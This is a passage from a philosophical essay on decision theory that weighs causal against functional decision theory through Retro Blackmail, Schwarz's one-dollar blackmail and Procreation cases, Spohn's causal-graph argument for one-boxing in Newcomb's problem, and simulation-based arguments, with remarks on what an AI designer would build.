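A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. The original code is a common cause of the forecast and the agent's decision, and CDT has always allowed for common causes. She will add that the agent's choice at step 2 is one of the code's effects, and that choosing differently would not change the code. They disagree about whether the agent should reason as the computation itself, as Soares holds, or as one instance of it, as she does. The exchange clarifies this disagreement but gives neither side a reason to change its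 mind.

One can also doubt that the old procedure settled the decision. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns. He stresses that people have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. He rejects the idea that their final choice merely reveals a view they already held, because he thinks it contradicts the common-sense notion that a person can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. His point has some force for human participants, since a person may think of an argument that the predictor never considered. It has much less force for a deterministic program whose code and inputs the researcher knows, because the researcher can trace any reconsideration too.

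A commenter on Soares's notes thinks the choice of program also depends on what the predictor can work out. Suppose you are still undecided between CDT and a rival theory, and a predictor can work out what each theory recommends but not which one you will adopt. The commenter thinks you then have no incentive to turn yourself into a one-boxer because of that predictor. You would instead have reason to change into a successor of your undecided self, which might still take its own history into account.

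The commenter's point gives reason to doubt that abandoning CDT late would help in Retro Blackmail. The agent's past procedure was CDT, which had already settled the matter by favoring payment. Soares's account explains how a different original program would have protected the agent, but it doesn't give a CDT agent any reason, by its own standard, to become that program.

### A blackmailer who asks for one dollar

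The critics have had the better examples so far, but Schwarz answers with a simpler one. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks you should clearly pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because someone disposed to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz questions how that is relevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

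Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT could end up in this position. You are also certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing won't deter anyone. He calls it insane to refuse, but he concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay, and that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

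The example depends on the blackmailer being very reliable. Suppose ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million. If a policy of paying always attracts the blackmailer, it costs you $1. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1 million times the chance that the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse. If that chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $1,000, and even someone who judges by policies should pay. Refusing is the better policy only if the chance is below one in a million.

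If the blackmailer is that reliable, the case is as awkward for the program that CDT selects as for FDT. A designer who follows CDT and installs the program before the blackmailer reads it would make the agent refuse, even in the rare case where a demand came. Schwarz can say, as he does about one-boxing, that such an agent is carrying out an earlier decision. The $1 case therefore supports paying when an agent is free to decide on the spot, but it doesn't show that a designer should leave the agent free.

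Schwarz's example also does not justify everything the CDT agent does in Retro Blackmail. At step 2, the researcher has not released the virus or demanded anything, so the defense that the agent is already being blackmailed does not yet apply. To defend the agent's refusal to protect itself, the causal decision theorist has to return to the claim that doing so would not influence the forecast. The example is persuasive about step 4, but most of the critics' argument concerns step 2.

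The example also raises the question of how to measure a decision theory's success. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. Schwarz points out that among people who face a blackmailer's demand, followers of CDT do far better than followers of FDT. People known to follow FDT do better in another sense, because they receive fewer demands. One commenter replied that if the blackmailer were infallible, nobody who was going to refuse could receive a demand, so the comparison would involve an impossible situation. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He thought a better test was how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, but admitted that he could not prove it was better.

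Another commenter passed on dxu's argument that the person considering the demand may exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's forecast. Whether that person is real would then depend on whether she pays. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He accepted that the argument pointed to something about how the demand arose, but he didn't think this was relevant to what one should do about it.

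Schwarz uses the critics' own method against them in a further case, Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that the man will have children if he follows FDT, and will be much worse off than a follower of CDT.

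The father's reasoning plays the same part in Procreation as the old instance's does in Retro Blackmail, so the case is more than another appeal to intuition. A critic who wants the agent to treat the old instance's conclusion as varying with its own must either accept the result in Procreation or explain why the father is different. One of Schwarz's commenters argued that the case is inconsistent because the father would have had a father in the same position, and so on back through the generations. That argument assumes that every ancestor certainly made the same choice for the same reason, but Schwarz supposes only that the father probably did.

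### Leaving the repair to the machine

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to answer the objection that programmers needn't solve decision theory themselves, because an intelligent system would notice and correct its own systematic failures. They reply that a system has an incentive to get better at hitting its current optimization target but, by default, no incentive to replace that target. A CDT agent will fix what counts as a failure by its own causal standard, but it won't fix its vulnerability to Retro Blackmail, because by that standard the fix would be a mistake.

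They conclude that the right preferences aren't enough, because a system also needs a satisfactory way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Testing might not reveal the problem, since advanced systems may meet situations their programmers never imagined. In Retro Blackmail, anyone with access to the agent's original source code could exploit the weakness, and later versions would inherit it. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, dxu similarly concludes that there is "no real way for a CDT agent to fix itself".

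A causal decision theorist will object to the word "repair", which assumes that something is broken. In her view, the agent has already replaced CDT with the best program available to it, and the change the critics want would make it worse off. This reply repeats the original disagreement about whether CDT is mistaken, but it gives the critics most of what they need for their practical claim. If the agent won't adopt a program that refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, engineers who want such a program will have to write it into the first version. The earlier reply, that a designer could have prevented the loss, leads to the same conclusion.

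It is less clear what the engineers should write instead. Soares and Fallenstein want agents to respect logical connections between computations as well as causal ones, but they say that satisfactory optimization targets are "not yet well understood". Under the method Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it does not in fact have. Schwarz worries about this method because, in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommended two would imply both that the opaque box was empty and that it contained a million dollars. Until someone solves this problem, engineers can forbid payment in the cases they foresee, but they have no complete general rule to install.

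The argument against leaving repair to the system also applies only to an agent that evaluates every proposed change with the decision theory it already has. People who give up CDT usually do so because they come to think that an argument against it is sound, and seldom because they have calculated that the change will have good effects. Retro Blackmail does not rule out an artificial agent that revises its decision theory in the same way, but engineers would have to build the agent so that such arguments could change how it acts even when CDT recommended against the change.

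## Spohn's argument that a causal agent should one-box without a special program

Both sides in the dispute over Retro Blackmail assume that an agent following CDT will take both boxes once the prediction has been made, unless someone changed its program beforehand. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) rejects that assumption. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, along with the usual reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, but that reply came to sound "self-pitying" to him. He now argues that causal decision theorists have left out one of the causes in the problem, the agent's own decision. Once they include it, he thinks, CDT recommends taking one box.

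### An early decision in the toxin puzzle

The argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983 and Burgess also compared with Newcomb's problem. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers you $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink the toxin at noon the next day, and checks your intention with a "cerebroscope", an imaginary brain-reading device. You can foresee having no reason to drink once the reading is over, so it seems you cannot form the intention.

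Spohn represents such problems with causal graphs, which have arrows from causes to effects and three kinds of node. An *action node* stands for something the agent can do, such as drinking or not drinking. An *occurrence node* stands for anything else that may happen, such as the reading or the payment. A *decision node* stands for the whole state of mind in which the agent settles what to do, including its beliefs, its desires and the intention they lead to. Most decision theorists use "decision node" for what Spohn calls an action node, and he thinks this usage has obscured the difference between deciding and acting.

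Without a decision node, the graph of the toxin puzzle consists of two separate chains, one from drinking to how you feel and one from the reading to whether you get the money. Drinking therefore looks like a pure loss. Adding the decision changes this only if you decide early enough. A decision made at noon causes the act but comes too late to affect the reading, so at noon you should decide not to drink. But the scientist asked you to decide before midnight, and a decision made by then causes both the reading and, twelve hours later, the act. Deciding to drink then has better effects than deciding not to, because it brings you $10,000 and a few bad hours, while deciding not to drink brings you neither.

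Unlike a mere plan, a decision in this sense includes the intention to stick to it and a refusal to reconsider, so at noon you pick up the glass and drink without further thought. Spohn grants that people sometimes decide twice about the same thing, like a fiancée who sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later just as sincerely no longer wants to. But he argues that nobody can expect this of herself, because if she expects to decide again later, she hasn't decided yet.

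Burgess thinks a reason to intend to drink need not be a reason to drink. On Spohn's account, the agent has to justify only one decision, which covers both the intention and the drinking. They therefore disagree about whether she still has to decide at noon whether to drink. Spohn's agent gets the money because she doesn't ask herself that question then. Anyone who did would find it hard to think of a reason to drink.

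### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn compares four graphs of Newcomb's problem. In all of them, the act and the prediction both affect the agent's winnings, but the other arrows differ.

| Graph | Other arrows | Choice it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Both boxes |
| Ordinary, with an added arrow | From act to prediction | One box |
| Eells's | From a hidden factor to the prediction and to the decision; from the decision to the act | Both boxes |
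| Spohn's | From the decision to the prediction and to the act | One box |

For graphs without a decision node, Spohn uses a standard rule. The agent should choose the act h for which

Σ u(h, w) × p_h(w)

is greatest, where the sum runs over the ways w that the occurrences might turn out, u(h, w) is the utility of doing h if w happens, and p_h(w) is the probability of w given that the agent does h. He also assumes that anything causally independent of the act is independent of it in probability, and regards this assumption as characteristic of CDT. In the ordinary graph, the box is therefore equally likely to be full whichever act the agent chooses, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

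The added arrow makes the probabilities depend on the act, so the agent calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Nobody would dispute one-boxing if the act really influenced the prediction. Taken literally, though, the arrow means backward causation, which Spohn calls absurd. He still thinks this graph represents the problem correctly, so he has to interpret the arrow differently.

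The graph with the hidden factor comes from a 1982 book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who wanted to explain why the act and the prediction match so well. Neither causes the other, so Eells inferred that something earlier causes both. That factor can influence the act only through the decision, because the decision is a complete cause of the act.

Eells concluded that an agent who knows its own state of mind should take both boxes. Suppose that half of all people have a certain trait, and that the predictor detects it without error and fills the box for those who have it. People with the trait reach a state of mind that leads them to one-box 99% of the time, and people without it do so 1% of the time. A stranger who sees you take one box can be 99% confident that you have the trait and that the box is full. But you already know the beliefs and desires behind your choice, and these contain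 all the evidence about the trait that your act could provide. Philosophers say that your self-knowledge *screens off* the act from the prediction. Your credence that the box is full is therefore the same for both acts, so you should take the extra $1,000.

Eells offered this as a defense of EDT, since it means that a sufficiently self-aware follower of EDT will two-box. Eells and Sober explain in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* that the defense assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning roughly that once you know about the cause, you can learn nothing more about one effect from another. They then defend EDT without that assumption.

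Spohn accepts Eells's reasoning about Eells's graph but sees no need for a hidden factor. He suggests that the decision itself is the common cause, a move he calls "shamefully simple". The predictor detects that the agent has decided to take only the opaque box and puts the million in it. Deciding on one box then causes the million to be there, with 99% reliability, and CDT should count that effect.

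Anyone who accepts the two-clause program already accepts a causal graph in which the designer's choice of program on Monday causes both Tuesday's forecast and Friday's act. Spohn's graph has the same shape, with the agent's own decision in place of the installation. Causal decision theorists agree about what to do when one's choice causes both the forecast and the act, so Spohn needs to defend the claim that an ordinary agent facing the boxes is, or ever was, in that position.

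### Removing the decision from the graph

An agent deliberating about boxes normally considers its acts and their consequences, but not its own state of mind. Spohn wants such an agent to reach the right answer too, so he needs a rule for converting a graph that contains the decision into one that doesn't. He calls graphs that contain the decision *reflexive* and calls the conversion, which has two steps, a *truncated reduction*.

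The reduction deletes a node and records the connections that ran through it as arrows. If A caused C and C caused B, deleting C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C caused both A and B, deleting C leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. This last arrow means only that something outside the smaller graph connects A and B, not that one causes the other.

The truncation then deletes every arrow leading into the act, because the agent itself sets the act. Soares and Fallenstein use the same operation, which comes from Judea Pearl's method.

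These steps would support two-boxing if applied to Spohn's own graph. The prediction comes before the act, so deleting the decision would leave an arrow from prediction to act. Truncation would remove that arrow and leave the ordinary graph. Spohn therefore changes the rule for decision nodes. When the deleted node is a decision, the new arrows always run from the act to the decision's other effects, even backward in time. An arrow from act to prediction survives truncation, which gives the graph with the added arrow. Spohn calls this arrow a "shadow arrow", left behind by a common cause that the smaller graph omits.

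Under the modified rule, not every correlation is a reason to one-box. In Eells's graph, the act is the decision's only effect, so deleting the decision creates no arrow between act and prediction. The deletion does create an arrow from the hidden factor to the act, but truncation removes that arrow, so the agent should still take both boxes.

Spohn defends the change by considering a side effect of the decision that appears after the act. Under the unmodified rule, the arrow would run from the act to the side effect and remain. He thinks it would be arbitrary for an agent to consider a late side effect but ignore an early one when the causal structure is the same.

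This is a good reason to treat early and late side effects alike, but a two-boxer can do that by ignoring both. She only has to truncate first, cutting the arrow from the decision to the act before she deletes the decision. Let r be the probability that the agent is in a one-boxing state of decision. The box is then full with probability 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r) whichever act the agent performs, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. Spohn deletes the decision first. With the same graph and numbers, the box is then full with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes, so the change in order makes one-boxing better.

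Whether a causal agent should one-box depends on what it is choosing. If it is choosing its state of decision, a causal theory has to count everything that state causes, including the prediction. If its state of decision is already in the past when it chooses an act, so is the prediction. Spohn's account of deciding supports the first view, while most defenders of two-boxing have in mind an agent in the second position.

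The same issue arises over what the agent knows about itself. Spohn adopts Eells's condition that at the first decision node p(δ₀) = 1 for a particular state δ₀, which means the agent is certain which state of decision it is in. But this certainty would screen off the act from the prediction in Spohn's graph, just as it does in Eells's, because an agent that already knows its decision learns nothing about the prediction from its act. Spohn avoids this by removing the certainty, and everything that follows from it, before the agent calculates. He has held since the 1970s that a model used for deciding should not assign probabilities to the acts under consideration. An agent's belief that it will take one box comes from having decided to, so the belief can't help it decide. That principle has wide support, and Spohn applies it consistently, but it means that his agent sets aside the knowledge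 on which Eells's argument for two-boxing relied.

### Three stories about smoking

With the added arrow, Spohn's agent arrives at the same figures as a follower of EDT. Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that his view still differs from EDT.

- Smoking causes lung cancer, as it really does. You should not smoke.
- Smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. If you have the desire, you should smoke, since abstaining won't rid you of the gene. This story has the structure of Eells's graph.
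- Smoking is harmless, but the *desire* to smoke causes lung cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. You should not smoke, and should not even want to. This story has the structure of Spohn's graph.

A follower of EDT who knows little about her own mind would abstain in all three stories, because smoking is bad news in each. Spohn disagrees with her about the gene story. A self-aware follower of EDT like Eells's would smoke in the gene story, but also in the story about the harmful desire, since she already knows that she has the desire. So Spohn's set of verdicts matches neither kind of EDT. He counts evidence only when the agent's own decision is the common cause behind it, and he denies that two-boxing is part of the definition of CDT. If it were, Eells's theory could not have counted as a version of EDT.

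The verdict about the harmful desire is less obvious than Spohn makes it sound. Someone who has wanted to smoke for twenty years has already suffered whatever harm the desire did in that time. Unless abstaining weakens the desire, it deprives her of a pleasure without protecting her from any harm. Spohn answers that a rational person who knew the facts wouldn't have the desire. That is useful advice for someone whose desires respond to such knowledge, provided she gets it before the harm is done.

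### Committed all along

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but nobody does in Newcomb's problem, where the agent usually hears about the predictor only when the boxes are in front of her. It seems she can decide only after the prediction, in which case her decision can't have caused it.

Spohn replies that the agent may begin to deliberate at the boxes without deciding there. She may have been committed to one-boxing all along, "simply by being rational", and discover this as she deliberates. The predictor noticed her consistent rationality and correctly predicted that she would one-box. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to have decided something one has never considered, and says that this "may be the weak part" of his account, though he insists it is the only one. He compares such a decision to a belief like the one that there are no polar bears in Africa,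 which you held before anyone asked you.

The comparison shows that a person can have an answer before the question comes up, but not that the answer will be "one box". A convinced two-boxer has also had her answer for years, and a good predictor will have noticed. When she stands at the boxes and discovers what she was committed to, she should infer that the opaque box is empty. If she then reads Spohn and changes her mind, she makes a new decision, which did not cause the prediction.

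The reply is also circular. One-boxing is rational only if Spohn's graph is correct for the agent, which requires that she decided before the prediction, and she is supposed to have decided before the prediction because she is rational. An agent who has always been committed to one-boxing fits this description, so her commitment and her reasons support each other. But the argument gives an agent who wasn't committed before the prediction no reason to one-box after it.

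Schwarz interprets Spohn as advising us all to bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet a predictor. This would break the circle, because it gives people something to do before the prediction. Schwarz thinks it is bad advice for someone who knows nothing about which predictors exist. He imagines Newcomb's Revenge, which has the usual two boxes, but the demon has investigated what you would do in the *original* problem. She leaves the opaque box empty if you would take one box there and puts in $1,000,000 if you would take both. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

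With infallible predictors, the one-boxer is $999,000 ahead in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 behind in Newcomb's Revenge. Binding oneself to one-box therefore earns more on average only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the original is much more likely, because people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, and hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. The commenter is right that some predictors are more common than others, and a designer can use that information. But this argument makes the case for early commitment depend on the world the agent lives in, whereas Spohn wanted it to follow from being rational.

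Schwarz's reading also leaves out part of Spohn's claim. Two-boxers already recommend that anyone who expects to meet a predictor bind themselves in advance. Spohn makes the more controversial claim that a rational person who never did so was committed anyway.

### A longer decision and an uncuttable link

Some philosophers who share Spohn's conclusion have tried to remove the weak part of his argument. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) treat a decision as a process that has started by the time the predictor interviews the player and ends when she takes the boxes, so they think it is a mistake to look for the moment of decision. The common cause of the prediction and her choice is the first stage of that process, so she needn't have made up her mind at the interview and may change it several times afterward.

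Viger and colleagues compare the process to a golf swing. Golfers who skip the follow-through hit bad shots, even though it comes after the ball has gone, because a swing that ends well has to begin differently. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop once the ball is in the air, since stopping then can't affect it. If she swings with that in mind, she will keep hitting bad shots. Similarly, they argue, a player who is going to take the second box will already have seemed to the predictor like someone who would. They agree that a friend who replaces the player at the last minute should take both boxes, since the predictor never examined the friend.

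The analogy is a good argument for starting the swing with the intention of finishing it, and two-boxers accept the equivalent point about the interview. It is less helpful when a golfer finds, after the ball has gone, that she can stop without strain. Viger and colleagues would answer that if she had stopped, the earlier part of her swing would have been different. They likewise say that if a player who won the million in Newcomb's problem had taken both boxes, her psychology would have been different beforehand and the box would have been empty. These are backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from a change in the present to a change in the past, and Lewis's causal approach excludes them. Viger and colleagues say they are not defending an evidence-based theory, but the defining feature of CDT was that the agent holds fixed what its choice can't influence, and an agent that reasons in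 this way no longer does so.

Poellinger's doctoral dissertation, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), also replies to Spohn and arrives at one-boxing. Poellinger objects that Spohn has added to the story, since nothing in Nozick's version implies that the agent has a predisposition that settles her choice. With this addition, deciding becomes finding out what one was already inclined to do, which is far from the usual picture of an agent who imagines each option and picks the best.

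Poellinger's main criticism concerns the common cause that the shadow arrow might stand for. If that cause is the agent's state of decision again, explaining the arrow requires another graph containing the decision, which contains another arrow to explain, and so on forever. If it is some past state whose connection with the act we must leave intact, the agent can't test her options by imagining that she sets the act. She can only observe which things occur together, and that is evidential reasoning.

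Spohn can answer the charge of a regress. The smaller graph doesn't contain the decision, and the arrow refers to a larger graph in which every arrow is an ordinary causal one, so no further explanation is needed. The charge of evidential reasoning is harder to answer if the agent hasn't settled her decision when the prediction is made. If she has, the larger graph gives her a causal reason for deciding on one box, and Poellinger's objection has less force.

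Poellinger's own solution is to add a new kind of link to causal graphs. An "epistemic contour" is an undirected, one-to-one connection that carries information both ways and stays in place when we imagine intervening on the act. Poellinger places one between the act and the prediction, so that supposing a different act means supposing a different prediction, which determines how the predictor prepares the boxes. This avoids both the hidden predisposition and the backward arrow. But a one-to-one connection can't represent a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time. The graph also assumes that supposing a different act changes the prediction, and someone who holds that the prediction is fixed will ask why it should.

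This exchange rests on a disagreement about whether a deliberating agent should think of her act as an intervention, something she sets independently of its normal causes. Schwarz describes a proposal by Meek and Glymour, whose account Spohn says is very close to the one he developed in the 1970s. Meek and Glymour suggest that followers of EDT and CDT can use the same formula and disagree only about whether the act is an intervention. Taking one box makes the million likely if the act isn't an intervention, but if it is, the correlation disappears and the million is exactly as likely as before.

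In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) considers how confident agents are that they are intervening. He finds that the most natural way of extending Meek and Glymour's framework fails, and offers a more general "interventionist decision theory". Even certainty that one is intervening may not be enough to justify two-boxing. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern points out that the usual argument fails for agents with "exotic evidence" about things causally downstream. Suppose a reliable informant has told you that you will leave with either exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000. If you take only one box, it must be full, however freely you choose. An ordinary player has no such informant, so this doesn't justify Spohn's arrow, but it shows that his assumption linking causal and probabilistic independence needs a restriction.

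### Whether the cut-off returns

A decision can cause a prediction only if the decision comes first. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes at birth, before the agent has any beliefs or desires. Then the agent's decision can't cause the prediction. If the prediction is still accurate, the genes must influence both the prediction and the decision, so they take the place of the hidden factor in Eells's graph. By Spohn's own account, that graph supports taking both boxes.

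So Spohn's argument still has a cut-off, which is the moment the agent's commitment forms. An agent who follows Spohn should take one box if the predictor's information is an effect of that commitment, and both boxes otherwise. Son-of-CDT has the same two rules, except that its cut-off is the moment of installation.

Viger and colleagues try to extend one-boxing to predictions made in the remote past. They suppose that the predictor foresees a long causal chain, only the last small part of which consists of the player's thoughts, and they place the common cause in the remote past too. But this turns Spohn's graph back into Eells's, because the common cause is no longer part of the player's deciding. They can still recommend taking one box because they accept backtracking counterfactuals, but Spohn can't make the same argument because he wants to keep CDT.

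The cut-off may fall earlier on Spohn's view than it did for the designer who installed a program on Monday. If the agent has been committed to one-boxing since its first version, a predictor who read its code on Sunday was reading an effect of that commitment, and the agent should take one box. Two agents who had always been committed to one-boxing would also treat Wednesday's predictor alike, even if an administrative delay kept one of them from accessing its own code until Thursday. The critics' complaint about arbitrary dates therefore loses much of its force against an agent that has followed Spohn from the start, though not against one that began with ordinary CDT. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher consults the agent's original code. If that code contained the commitment to refuse, the researcher's forecast is an effect of it, but an agent that comes to agree with Spohn only at step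 2 does so too late to affect the forecast.

The case of two copies of a program is harder. If the commitment exists before the copying, it causes both copies to cooperate, and Spohn's graph applies. If each copy decides afterward, the two decisions share an origin but neither causes the other, as in Eells's graph, so each copy should defect.

Spohn's *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a later funding proposal, is more favorable to cooperation. Standard game theory looks for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player could gain by changing only her own choice. It also treats the players' choices as probabilistically independent because neither causes the other. Spohn calls this inference a fallacy, since two choices may have a common cause. He proposes *dependency equilibria*, in which each player does what is best given how the others' choices are correlated with her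 own. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if the players are certain to make the same choice.

On this account, the correlation arises because the players' states of decision are "causally entangled". The 2012 argument would treat two kinds of entanglement differently. If each player's visible resolve helps to produce the other's, her decision affects what the other does, and a causal theory should count that effect. If the players merely had the same upbringing or the same source code, neither's present decision affects the other, and cooperation needs a justification that Spohn's treatment of Newcomb's problem doesn't supply.

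### What a designer would build

A designer who accepted Spohn's view would not need to write a clause about predictors or store a date. She would give the agent a causal model in which its decisions cause its acts and anything else they affect, such as what an observer concludes from reading its code. She would also need to include Spohn's modified rule for drawing arrows when the agent leaves its decision out of the model. With the unmodified rule, the agent would get the ordinary graph and take both boxes.

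The agent must also make such decisions early and not reopen them. An agent that used Spohn's model but decided afresh in front of the boxes would correctly conclude that its decision came too late to affect the prediction, and would take both. So the designer still has to provide what other causal decision theorists call binding. Spohn includes binding in the meaning of "decision", so it looks less like an addition to the theory, but the designer has the same engineering task.

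Early commitment helps only if the predictor can detect it. In the funding application, Spohn describes commitment as letting others see that one is determined early on. He thinks ordinary social life depends on people revealing their states of mind through speech, gestures, facial expressions and actions. An artificial agent can reveal its commitment more directly if others can inspect its code. A designer who followed Spohn would therefore have a reason to make that code easy to interpret correctly, at least where she expected predictors to reward the commitment.

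It is also less strange to call software "committed all along" than to say this of a person. A deterministic program's response to Newcomb's problem is fixed when someone writes the program, even if nobody ever runs it on that problem. But this is equally true of a program that runs ordinary CDT, which takes both boxes. Fixing a response early is useful only if it is the right one, so somebody has to choose the program with that in mind.

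The remaining difficulty is finding a general rule for agents that make many decisions and may change between them. The standard rule is enough for Newcomb's problem, which needs only one decision node and one action node. Spohn wrote in 2012 that he didn't know the general rule and thought nobody did. *Sophisticated choice*, a familiar candidate, has the agent predict what its later self will want and plan around it, while *resolute choice* has it stick to the original plan. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) argues that sophisticated choice is inadequate in general and proposes that an agent rank the changes it might undergo by how favorable they are and let that ranking guide its strategy.

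In the funding application, Spohn says that learning usually improves one's point of view and forgetting makes it worse. An agent that walks up to two transparent boxes has learned something since it made its commitment. If it trusts its better-informed self more, it may have reason to reconsider and take both boxes, and a good predictor would foresee this. A designer who wanted the commitment to hold would have to make the agent rank its earlier point of view higher in such cases, even though it knew less then.

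## Causal agents that may be inside the predictor's simulation

Spohn's argument can't help an agent that settles on one box only after the prediction. Another argument for one-boxing without a special program applies even to an agent that decides this late. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent. It also seems to the simulated agent that it is facing two boxes, so an agent in this situation can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet and will decide what to put in it based on what the agent chooses now.

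In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson offers this as a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes the same argument and mentions a paper on it, written twenty years earlier, that the journal *Mind* rejected.

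### Weighing the two possibilities

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulated one. (Philosophers call credences about who, where or when one is *self-locating*.) If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more than two-boxing by

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000.

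Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, its expected payoff is $499,500 higher from taking one box than from taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever s, the probability that the agent is simulated, exceeds 1/1,001, so even an agent that is 99.8% sure of being real should take one box.

This is ordinary CDT, applied by an agent that gives credence s to the hypothesis that the million depends on its choice. An agent sure it is real would give that hypothesis no credence. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the order of events. The simulated agent chooses, the predictor fills the box accordingly, and then the real agent chooses, so each cause comes before its effect. The agent's uncertainty about its place in this order is not a problem for CDT. One reply to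 the post compares the agent to someone who knows from family stories that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

The agent must also want its real counterpart to have the money. Aaronson assumes this, and Neal suggests that the simulated person might sympathize with the real one, or might already have planned to give the winnings to charity. The forum post concedes that the argument may fail here. An agent that cared only about its own future pleasure would gain nothing by enriching its real counterpart if it were the simulation, so it would take both boxes. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent goals about the real world.

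For the same reason, being unsure whether it is the original or the copy does not make an agent cooperate with the other. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that wants only its own payoff loses one unit by cooperating, whichever it is. If both agents instead wanted the original to do well, the original would lose one unit by cooperating and gain two units if the copy cooperated. An agent that thought it equally likely to be either would therefore expect its cooperation to gain the original half a unit on average.

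Self-locating doubt can also weaken the effect of what an agent observes. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that hears the request normally concludes that the coin landed tails and that paying would only lose it $100. But if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the request after heads, the agent may be in that simulation. If the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, paying is worth $499,950 more on average than refusing, and the forum post concludes that a causal agent should pay. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, explains that a simulation works only if the agent can't tell it from reality. The agent therefore has to reason without knowing its exact position,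 which Treutlein calls "more updateless" reasoning.

### Whether an accurate predictor must simulate

Neal thinks nobody could predict difficult choices so reliably without measuring and simulating the relevant parts of a person's brain. The simulation would be a second conscious being if functionalism is right that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. The predictions could still be wrong 1% of the time if, for example, a careless assistant sometimes filled the wrong box after a faithful simulation. But if the simulation went wrong whenever a participant thought of a certain argument, anyone who thought of it could reasonably expect to beat the predictor.

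Aaronson argues that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about you. You could base the choice on any thought or memory, for instance by taking one box if some names from a childhood summer camp have an odd total number of letters. Anyone who can predict your choice must then be able to reproduce that memory.

This shows that a predictor must know a great deal to be right about *every possible* chooser, but most people don't choose by counting letters. When a commenter on the post doubted that prediction requires complete emulation, Aaronson defined a complete emulation of you as anything that can predict your behavior. The commenter objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain, and Aaronson answered again that you could base the choice on any feeling or memory you cared about. The same commenter later pointed out that if Aaronson's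 solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew and accepted it. Under Aaronson's definition, even that forecast would count as a copy of you, but it would not involve the experience of standing in front of two boxes.

Simulation is more plausible for software. A predictor with the agent's code can run it on the inputs the agent will later receive, and the agent may have no way to tell whether it is in the simulation. But a predictor can also analyze the code without running it, or prove that it will return a certain answer.

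### Dividing credence among copies

An imperfect predictor makes it harder to say how likely the agent is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and if it lands tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. This predictor is right 75% of the time. Before the toss, a one-boxing policy has an expected value of $750,000 and a two-boxing policy $251,000.

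There are two standard ways for the agent to divide its credence:

- *Halfing* keeps the credence in each result of the coin at one-half, since the agent was going to face the boxes either way. It then splits the credence in tails evenly between the real agent and the simulation, so s is 1/4.
- *Thirding* gives each position a credence in proportion to how often the agent can expect to occupy it. The real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulated agent after tails are equally common, so s is 1/3.

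The terms "halfer" and "thirder" come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Halfers think that when she wakes she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, while thirders think it should be 1/3.

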